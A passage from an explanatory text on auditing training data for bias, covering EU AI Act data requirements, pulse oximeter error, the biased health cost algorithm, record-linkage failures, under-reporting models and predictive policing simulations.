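There is little evidence that datasheets prevent mistakes. In 2023 Black and colleagues knew of some preliminary evaluations, but none that tested datasheets while a team was building a real model. The argument for them is mostly common sense. People who have to describe how they collect data may notice a problem while they can still fix it. An accurate datasheet can also help an auditor later, even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

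Ceccon and colleagues point out that most documentation formats are qualitative. A statement like "some groups may be underrepresented" is true of almost any dataset and gives an auditor nothing to test. Their Data Bias Profile instead reports measurements of underrepresentation, wrong labels and how much the inputs reveal about group membership. For the last of these, they train a second model to predict group membership from the inputs. They call the profile a proof of concept. It is easy to produce because it needs only the dataset, but it can't replace an account of where the data came from.

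### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of this work will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Companies that develop such systems must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. The article lists what these practices must cover, including:

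- "data collection processes and the origin of data", along with the original purpose of collecting any personal data;
- "relevant data-preparation processing operations, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation";
- "examination in view of possible biases" that are likely to endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

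The practices must also include measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must suit the system's purpose and represent the people concerned well enough. As far as possible, they must be "free of errors and complete".

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

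The amendment also changed who may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. It moved the permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and it must delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A bank that wants an attrition table by ethnicity would have to meet these conditions.

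Article 10 does not specify how to examine data for bias. For example, it leaves unclear whether a company could report only the overall percentage of blanks instead of producing an attrition table for each group. Ceccon and colleagues criticised the original Act for this omission, and the amendment did not change that part of the text. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for amending the Act.

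## Auditing how the data were collected

An attrition table shows only losses among people who were already in the data, and it doesn't show which recorded values are wrong. To find faults in collection, an auditor usually has to compare the dataset with something outside it, such as a census, readings from a more accurate instrument or a second outcome for the same people.

### Whom the data cover

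Even databases that are supposed to cover everyone leave people out. In *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021), Christen and Schnell draw on decades of work with such databases. Tax and census files tend to miss people without a fixed address, and health files may miss international students who have no national health number. If some private hospitals refuse to share their records, a health database leaves out patients who are richer than average. The count for a group can also be too high, because many organisations learn late or never that someone has died or moved away.

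The basic test compares each group's share of the data with its share of the people the model will serve. If under-25s make up 6% of a bank's training records but 12% of its applicants, their share of the data is half what it should be. To test whether this harms the model, the auditor can train it on a quarter, half and then all of the group's records, measuring the group's true positive rate on the same held-out people each time. If the rate climbs from 60% to 68% to 74%, more records would probably help. If it stays near 74%, the team should look for another cause of the model's errors on the group.

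The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru of three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, that classified faces as male or female. The standard test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a program could do well overall while failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

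Those figures are out of date. By the time Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

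### How accurately an instrument measures each group

Even a dataset that includes everyone can be less accurate for some people than for others. If *X* is the recorded value and *X\** the true one, the auditor checks whether the average error, E[*X* − *X\** | *X\**, S], is the same in every group S among people with the same true value. This requires a sample of people for whom both values are available.

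Pulse oximeters, which usually clip to a finger and estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, are a well-documented example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the reading as an indirect measure and a blood sample from an artery as the gold standard. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, studies that compared the two found that oximeters might miss low oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

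Suppose a hospital gives extra oxygen to anyone with a blood oxygen reading below 90%. Two patients both have a true level of 88%, but the oximeter shows 88% for one and 91% for the other. The second patient gets no oxygen, and her record looks like that of a healthier person. If the hospital trains a model to predict who needs oxygen, using past treatment as the label, the error in her reading causes her to be wrongly labeled as not needing it.

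Something similar may be happening in sleep clinics, which often use oximeters to grade sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, took breathing events defined by airflow and checked how many also met an oxygen-based standard. Oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer events in Black participants than in white ones. Part of that gap could come from real differences in how far oxygen falls during an event, which only blood samples could settle. But an auditor whose dataset contained only the final severity grade would have no reason to question the oxygen readings.

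Regulation has been slow. The problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and others summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test on a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

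In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It asks for more study participants and, according to the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, recommends that manufacturers classify participants on the Monk Skin Tone scale. An auditor should likewise record skin tone where possible, because race is only a rough guide to it. The draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, including many that pharmacies sell. Lipnick and co-authors welcomed the draft but warned that it could cause unintended harms unless the FDA refined it.

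The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Even the final recommendations would not be binding. FDA clearance therefore doesn't guarantee that an oximeter works equally well on all skin tones, and an auditor should ask which devices produced the readings.

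### What the team uses as the label

Label bias means the team has measured the wrong thing, even if its instrument is accurate. In the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) writes *Y\** for what the team wants to know and *Ỹ* for the label it uses instead. Even when the label is right on average (E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y\**]), it can be too low for one group and too high for another.

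The standard example comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, they examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs over the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, so this seemed reasonable, and similar tools were widely used.

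The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They compared Black and White patients with the same risk score, first on cost and then on health. If the score measures health in the same way for both groups, it should satisfy E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White], where *R* is the score and *H* is health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
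|---|---|---|
| Cost over the following year, median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost over the following year, top 5% of risk scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile of risk scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm passes an audit against cost but fails one against health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, above which patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. This is because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. The developer had left race out of the inputs,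 but that did not prevent the problem.

The choice of health measure matters in a test like this because a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. These measurements exist only for patients who were tested, so the true gap could be larger.

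To test the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. They differed most on cost. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

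The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the label to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is better evidence for a remedy than the study's most quoted figure, which comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. That figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients qualifying automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the simulation, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

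An auditor can use the same method wherever a second outcome exists. The bank that counts any missed payment as failure could take applicants with the same score and compare how many in groups A and B repaid in full. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes AEquity, a measure that compares candidate labels using small samples. In a test on the health cost case, it needed 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. A team must collect more than one label to be able to choose the better one.

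### How records are joined

Many datasets combine files from different organisations. If the files share no reliable identity number, a program has to link them by name, date of birth and similar details, and these agree less often for some people than for others. Suppose the bank requires exact agreement on first name, surname and date of birth. These invented customers would all fail to match their own records:

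| Bank's file | Credit bureau's file | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | Anna Schmidt | She changed her surname when she married |
| María García López | Maria Garcia | The bureau's system accepts one surname and no accents |
| Yulia Sokolova | Julia Sokolowa | Two clerks converted the Cyrillic spelling differently |
| Gail Brown | Gayle Brown | A clerk took the name down by telephone |

The last error could happen to anyone, but the others mostly affect women and people whose names come from particular languages. Marriage makes matching especially difficult because, as Christen and Schnell note, a woman may change her surname and address at the same time. The linkage program then has little to compare except her first name, sex, and place and date of birth. If the bank treats unmatched applicants as having no credit history, it ignores their good repayment records.

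The bank can link more people by removing accents, comparing each part of a surname separately and accepting near matches. A looser rule also creates false links, for example between twins whose details differ only in the first name. Groups with fewer distinct surnames are likely to have more of these, so the auditor needs each group's rate of false links as well as its match rate. The auditor can test the rule on people who have the same identity number in both files by hiding the number, linking them by name and date of birth, and counting the missed and false links in each group.

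Linkage can also expose faults in the original files. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked US family doctors' records to the answers the same patients had given the Census Bureau. The records came from the American Family Cohort, which Gosciak and colleagues used to study delay. The linkage program compared Social Security numbers as well as names, addresses, sex and dates of birth, and identified 97.7% of eligible patients. Of these, 93.9% (5.86 million people) had a usable race or ethnicity in the Census data.

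About 4.7 million of the patients had a race or ethnicity in both sources, and for 8.0% the two entries disagreed. Another 1.13 million had none in their medical records. The medical records lacked an entry for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients, and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. A researcher with only the medical records could not have calculated those rates.

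Doctors' records listed two-thirds of the patients with mismatched race data as White, whereas the Census listed most of them as Hispanic or multiracial. Some of these mismatches probably come from the practices' intake forms. Of the patients whom the Census listed as multiracial and their doctor as a single race, 85.8% attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28.4% of the patients whom only the Census listed as Hispanic. An auditor who finds such a cluster can ask those practices for their forms.

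These faults changed the measured disparities. When race was taken from the medical records, 13.7% of Pacific Islander patients and 12.4% of White patients had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a difference that could be due to chance. When race was taken from the Census, the rates were 17.0% and 11.5%, and the gap roughly quadrupled to 5.5 percentage points. One reason is that White patients with no race in their medical records had unusually low rates of diabetes (7.1%), and using the Census data added them to the White group.

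However, an auditor can't assume that the Census entry is correct. Ouyang and colleagues compared the 2020 Census with a Census Bureau survey from 2019 to 2022 and found that 5.1% of people had different entries. Entries can differ because one person often answers for a whole household and because people change how they identify. An auditor with two sources should therefore calculate the disparity with each and report both results.

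### Which of these faults does most harm

An auditor who finds several faults needs to know which to fix first. Real datasets are a poor guide because their faults come mixed together, so Ceccon and colleagues added faults deliberately. They split each dataset first, then altered only the training and validation parts, leaving the test part as it was. They varied three things:

- *Underrepresentation*: they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group.
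- *Label bias*: they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones.
- *Proxies*: they varied how well the other inputs reveal group membership. To measure this, they trained a second model to predict the group and calculated its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

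They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, trained several types of model and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average difference in true positive rate, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. Some datasets have group labels for only two categories, and Adult appears twice because they tested two attributes.

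| Dataset and attribute | No added fault | Whole group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | AUC for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
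| German Credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two rows, Adult by sex and the chest X-rays. In the Adult data, removing 80% of the women widened the gap only from 8 points to 9, but removing all of them widened it to 21. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as leaving out every woman. When some labels are wrong, adding more of the group to the training data can widen the gap.

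Proxies explain much of the variation between datasets. Suppose half of the creditworthy applicants in group B have the wrong label. If the inputs reveal who is in group B, the model can learn to lower that group's scores without lowering group A's. If they don't, the model lowers its scores for similar applicants in both groups, so the gap stays small. The four rows with an AUC above 0.9 have the four largest gaps when all the labels are wrong. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing inputs one at a time, wrong labels widened the gap less. But a small gap can mean that both groups are worse off. In Folktables, German Credit and COMPAS, the wrong labels also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group.

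The test data are "unbiased" only in that nobody altered them for the experiment. COMPAS, for example, still has whatever faults were already in its record of reoffending. The team also changed labels at random within the group, whereas real errors tend to affect some people more than others, such as patients who live far from a hospital. The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels can do more harm than leaving people out of the data, but the sizes of these effects may differ in another dataset.

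### How the Data Bias Profile detects each fault

Ceccon and colleagues built the Data Bias Profile from these results. With S = 1 for the advantaged group and S = 0 for the disadvantaged one, its measures are:

representation difference = P(S = 1) − P(S = 0)

separation difference = ½ [(AUC₁ − AUC₀) + (xAUC₁₀ − xAUC₀₁)]

proxy strength = AUC of a model that predicts S from the other inputs

The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains an ordinary model and checks how well it separates favourable from unfavourable cases within the advantaged group (AUC₁) and within the disadvantaged group (AUC₀). Two more values compare cases across groups. xAUC₁₀ is the chance that the model ranks a favourable case from the advantaged group above an unfavourable case from the disadvantaged group, and xAUC₀₁ is the same with the groups swapped. The separation difference is the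 average of the gap between the AUCs and the gap between the xAUCs. If the AUCs are 0.85 and 0.75, and the xAUCs are 0.90 and 0.70, it is ½ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15. Wrong labels in the disadvantaged group should raise it, because they make that group's favourable and unfavourable cases harder to tell apart.

In tests with added faults, each measure responded to the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly steady under the other two, except that the separation difference hardly rose on COMPAS. The profile also helped in choosing a remedy. It showed strong proxies in Adult, grouped by marital status, and weak ones in Folktables. Removing the most revealing input greatly reduced the disparity in Adult but had almost no effect in Folktables.

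Each measure relies on an assumption that the dataset can't confirm. An auditor can't interpret a representation difference without knowing the groups' true shares of the population. A high separation difference suggests wrong labels only if the groups would otherwise be equally easy to predict, which may not be true if, say, one group has shorter credit histories. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may be impossible to tell from a real difference between groups. They also set no threshold for "too high", so the profile is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

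A low separation difference does not rule out a biased label either. The health cost label was badly biased, yet *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A test of how well a model predicts its own label could easily have missed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had a separate measure of health.

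### When underrepresentation does matter

*Gender Shades* and the bias-injection experiments tested different things, though they seem to disagree about whether poor representation harms a group. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors in finished products and could not inspect the companies' training data, so they could not isolate the cause of the errors. The later improvements don't identify the cause either, because Microsoft said that it had improved the classifier and revised its own tests as well as expanding its training data.

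The two results are also compatible if representation matters mainly when the outcome has to be predicted differently for different groups. If income and past repayment predict default in much the same way for everyone, a model trained on one group will work fairly well for another. It will do worse if the predictive features differ between groups, as they may when a classifier has learned to recognise women mainly from lighter-skinned faces. The amount of data matters too. In the Adult dataset, the gap stayed near its original size when a fifth of the women were kept, but not when all of them were removed.

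This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly on the *Gender Shades* products. The difference can't simply be that image models need a group represented in their training data and tabular models don't, because removing everyone with very dark skin from the Fitzpatrick17k training images widened the gap by only 2 points. It therefore makes sense to train on different fractions of a group's records before paying to collect more.

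Both lines of work support putting enough of each group in the *test* data. The errors reported in *Gender Shades* were easy to miss on test sets with few darker-skinned women. Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled records for evaluation, and they warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. In the loan example, the test set has only 50 borrowers in group B who repaid, so their 50% true positive rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With another 300 such borrowers, the margin would be about 5 points.

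## Auditing what goes unreported

Under-reporting is harder to detect than a blank cell because it leaves a zero that looks the same as a true zero, as in the bank's column for other loans. An auditor who counts blanks by group will miss it, and imputation methods won't correct it because the value isn't marked as missing.

Government records often have this fault, and it can affect some groups far more than others. US agencies routinely hold medical claims for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) starts from a criticism of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county screen reports of child maltreatment. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that the tool relies on data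 about families who use public services, and so "unfairly targets low-income families for child welfare scrutiny". The county has a record of a mother's therapy if Medicaid pays for it, but usually not if private insurance does.

### How a hidden zero biases a model

Eubanks described a mechanism, and Akpinar and colleagues turned it into a statistical model. Let *z* be the true value of a feature, such as the number of times a person saw a doctor last year. The recorded value *x* is the true value multiplied by a hidden indicator ξ, which is 1 if the visits reached the database and 0 if they did not:

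*x* = *z* × ξ, where P(ξ = 1 | S = *s*) = *m*ₛ

Here *m*ₛ is the reporting rate in group *s*. Nobody records the indicator ξ, so an analyst who sees *x* = 0 can't tell whether *z* or ξ was zero.

Take two people who each saw a doctor ten times. One has public insurance, so her record shows ten visits. The other has private insurance, so his shows none, just like the record of someone who never went. To see what this does to a model, suppose there are 400 people, 200 with each type of insurance. In each group, 100 people made ten visits and 100 made none. The true risk of a serious illness is 10% plus 3 percentage points per visit. (All of these numbers are invented.)

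| 100 people in each row | True visits | Recorded visits | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, ten visits | 10 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Public insurance, no visits | 0 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Private insurance, ten visits | 10 | 0 | 40% | 20% |
| Private insurance, no visits | 0 | 0 | 10% | 20% |

Bias enters during training because 100 of the 300 people with a recorded zero really made ten visits. The average risk of those 300 people is 20%, so the model learns a formula of 20% plus 2 points per visit. Bias enters again at prediction, when the model receives a zero for the privately insured man and gives him 20% instead of 40%. Correcting only the training moves his score further from the truth, to 10%, because the true formula is still applied to his recorded zero.

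Akpinar and colleagues prove that in a linear model with multiple features, the weight on an under-reported feature shrinks towards zero as more of its values go missing. Some of that weight moves to features correlated with it. The proof assumes that the true features have the same distribution in both groups.

To measure the effect on each group, they define the excess selection rate:

Δ(*s*, *C*) = P(Ŷ_X ≥ *c*_X | S = *s*) − P(Ŷ_Z ≥ *c*_Z | S = *s*)

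Ŷ_X is the prediction of a model that uses the recorded features, and Ŷ_Z is the prediction of a model that uses the true features. The cut-offs *c*_X and *c*_Z make each model select the same overall share, *C*. In the example, suppose an agency selects the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, so *C* is 25%. With true visits, 200 people tie for the highest risk, and choosing among them at random would select about 50 people, or 25%, from each group. With recorded visits, the agency selects 100 people with public insurance, or 50% of that group, and nobody with private insurance. The excess selection rate is +25 percentage points for the publicly insured and −25 for the privately insured.

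An auditor can't calculate this from an ordinary file, because it requires the true values. It is useful in simulations, or when a second source supplies the values missing from the first. Whether a positive excess is good or bad for the group depends on what selection leads to.

Akpinar and colleagues also measured the effect using real birth records from a US county. They trained a model to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. The task resembles that of Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers families voluntary support. When they set the mental and behavioural health features to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid, the model selected mothers on Medicaid about 10% more often. The original data probably already lacked some of the privately insured mothers' records, so the full effect could be larger. The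 result supports Eubanks's argument about the mechanism, though it doesn't measure the bias of the screening tool she criticised.

### When under-reporting narrows a gap

Hiding values usually lowers a group's selection rate. In census data, hiding years of education or hours worked made the model select fewer people from the affected group as likely high earners. In COMPAS data, hiding prior convictions made the model rate fewer people from the affected group as high risk.

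Under-reporting shrinks the gap in selection rates if the affected group would otherwise have the higher rate. Suppose the right selection rates for two equally large groups are 30% and 20%, and under-reporting in the first group changes both to 25%. An audit of selection rates would find no disparity, but the model would be rejecting people in the first group who should be selected.

Under-reporting can also raise a group's selection rate. Akpinar and colleagues show that, with a high cut-off, this happens when predictions vary more without the hidden feature than with it. Consider a health score that counts visits to a paediatrician and visits to an internist, who treats adults. Both raise the score, but people with many of one tend to have few of the other, so the counts partly offset each other. If each count has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.8, their sum has a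 standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.63. Hiding one count leaves the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and more people then have extreme scores. For features with normal distributions that are the same in both groups, the general condition is

(1/β₁) × Σ βⱼ Cov(*Z*₁, *Z*ⱼ) < −*c*

where *Z*₁ is the under-reported feature, the sum runs over the other features, the βs are the true weights and *c* is a positive constant that depends on the data. If all the weights and covariances are positive, the condition fails and the group loses out. Akpinar and colleagues think that the features in real data rarely satisfy it.

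### Why standard repairs fail

An analyst who suspects false zeros might delete the feature, replace the zeros with estimates, or delete the rows that contain them. Akpinar and colleagues tried all three on public datasets after hiding up to 90% of one feature's values in one group. They also generated artificial outcomes from a linear formula so they knew the right answer.

Deleting the feature also removes information about real differences between groups. Women in the census data worked an average of 35.4 hours a week and men worked 40.1, so a model without hours worked selected too many women as likely high earners. In the birth records, deleting the health features reversed the disparity between mothers on Medicaid and other mothers, and made the model select considerably more Black families when the overall selection rate was below about 7%.

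Replacing the zeros causes errors because many of them are true. In COMPAS, many defendants have no prior convictions, and the imputation added false ones to some of their records. After imputation, the group with hidden convictions was selected too often instead of too rarely. Deleting the rows with zeros recovered the true formula, but the disparity grew, for the same reason that the true formula gave the privately insured man an even lower score.

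Akpinar and colleagues' own method corrects both steps. For training, they adjust the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If *m* is the reporting rate, the adjusted loss for each person is

(1/*m*) × loss with the recorded value − ((1 − *m*)/*m*) × loss with the value set to zero

Suppose half of the values reach the file, so *m* = 0.5. On average, the loss with the recorded value is then half the loss with the true value plus half the loss with a zero. Doubling it and subtracting the loss with a zero leaves the loss with the true value. For prediction, they replace each recorded zero with the average true value among people in the same group who have a recorded zero. In the example of 400 people, that is 5 visits for those with private insurance and 0 for those with public insurance. The true formula then gives everyone with private insurance a risk of 25%, which is right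 on average, but the model still can't distinguish those who went to the doctor from those who didn't.

On COMPAS, the method reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. However, this was a favourable test, because the researchers had themselves hidden the convictions and generated the outcomes. They used the birth records only to study the harm, and left testing the method on real administrative data to future work. The version they tested also requires each person's group at prediction time, which may be illegal for a lender to use.

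The method also needs the reporting rate, which may come from an outside source such as a private insurer's claims. Otherwise, Akpinar and colleagues estimate it by training a second model to predict who has a non-zero entry, then averaging its predictions for people who have one. This assumes that values within each group go unreported purely by chance.

### Estimating reporting rates from duplicate reports

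An auditor can sometimes estimate the reporting rate without outside data, because several people may report the same incident. Residents of New York can call 311, the city's non-emergency service, about a fallen tree or a pothole. If one district sends in fewer reports than another, it may have fewer problems, or its residents may report fewer of them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that an auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the number of distinct incidents reported. They instead use the duplicate reports that this count discards.

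The first report establishes that an incident exists. From then on, the rate at which further reports arrive shows how readily people report it. If *Mᵢ* is the number of duplicates for incident *i*, and the city watches it from time *sᵢ* to time *eᵢ*, the estimated reporting rate is

λ = Σ *Mᵢ* / Σ (*eᵢ* − *sᵢ*)

This is the total number of duplicates divided by the total number of incident-days observed after the first report. The mean delay before an incident's first report is 1/λ. Here are two invented districts:

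| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents logged | 100 | 100 |
| Incident-days after the first report | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Duplicate reports | 300 | 60 |
| Reports per incident per day (λ) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Mean delay before the first report | 5 days | 20 days |

Both districts logged 100 incidents, but people in district B take four times as long to report one and leave more unreported. If every incident lasts 20 days, the chance that nobody reports it in that time is exp(−20λ), which is 2% in district A and 37% in district B. The estimated totals, including unreported incidents, would then be about 102 in A and 158 in B.

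Liu and colleagues start the observation period at the first report of an incident and end it when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after 100 days if that comes sooner. The end can depend on earlier reports, since cities often inspect sooner when more people complain, but it must not depend on later ones. For example, if the period always ended just before the second report, every incident would have zero duplicates.

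The method assumes that reports of an incident follow a Poisson process, arriving independently and at a constant average rate. The constant rate lets an auditor infer the unseen wait before the first report from the reports that follow it. The assumption fails if neighbours agree to call together, or if a crew marks the tree and people stop calling. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for problems in public places, but not for private ones such as bed bugs or food poisoning, where potential reporters are likely to talk to each other. The city also has to record which reports are duplicates.

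The simplest version fit real data poorly because far more incidents had no duplicate reports than a Poisson process would produce. Liu and colleagues therefore added a class of incidents that can receive only one report, such as a personal request to prune a tree. They estimated that about 66% of incidents in New York belonged to this class, so an auditor should treat the simple division as a first estimate.

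The researchers validated the model with data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which reached New York around noon on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Since the storm presumably caused most of the damage, the researchers could measure how long each incident took to be reported. They sorted the incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, and the bins' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The model is therefore good at comparing types of incident or neighbourhoods, but poor at estimating how long a particular tree had been down. A second test, which compared predicted delays with the time between first and second reports, gave similar results.

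### What the method found in New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues analysed 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens, while a less urgent problem with roots, sewers or pavements went unreported for an average of 111 and 221 days, respectively. The reporting rate varied up to threefold between smaller areas.

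People reported similar incidents faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer, whiter or had more college graduates. The number of incidents per tree had a slightly negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so an auditor who used it as a rough measure of reporting could have picked out the wrong neighbourhoods.

In Chicago, about 950,000 requests from 2019 to 2022 again showed that people reported urgent problems faster and that reporting rates varied widely between neighbourhoods. The associations with density and the share of Black residents were in the same direction as in New York, but those with some other characteristics were not, so an auditor in a third city would need to run the analysis again.

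One of the researchers, Bhandaram, works for New York's parks department, which gave the team internal data on inspections and repairs. This let them compare reporting delays with the city's own delays. For the most dangerous incidents, the median time from occurrence to repair was within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Slow reporting explained part of the difference, but in the Bronx people reported quickly and the city responded slowly.

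Liu and colleagues say the estimates are informing the department's operations. They write that the department was "actively considering" three changes: ranking incidents by when they probably happened instead of when someone reported them, putting more resources into neighbourhoods where people report slowly, and sending inspectors there without waiting for a call. They give no results from any of these changes.

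Complaint counts still influence newer systems. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained software to sort complaints to New York's buildings department and rewarded it for treating neighbourhoods equally. They measured equal treatment by the share of complaints referred as urgent. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 dangerous boilers, but one files 50 complaints and the other 25. If the software refers a fifth of the complaints from each, it passes this test but sends 10 inspectors to the first and 5 to the second. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge the problem and make a rough adjustment with census data. They recommend Liu and colleagues' correction but list correcting complaint rates as a priority for later work.

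### Crime reports and predictive policing

Most crimes have one victim and produce at most one report, so an auditor can't use duplicate reports to estimate how many crimes go unreported and usually needs a survey. According to the US national crime survey, victims reported 61% of aggravated assaults to the police in 2018 but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Critics have warned that systems trained on arrests send officers back to places they already patrol heavily. Developers such as PredPol replied that they use crimes reported by victims instead. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether using victim reports solves the problem.

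They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of people had been victims in the previous six months, and between 13% and 33% of victims had gone to the police. They generated crimes to match these rates, kept only the reported ones and trained a model similar to PredPol's on them. Each day the model chose 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots.

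Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18%, but the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1% of the true number. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model based on a moving average produced similar disparities.

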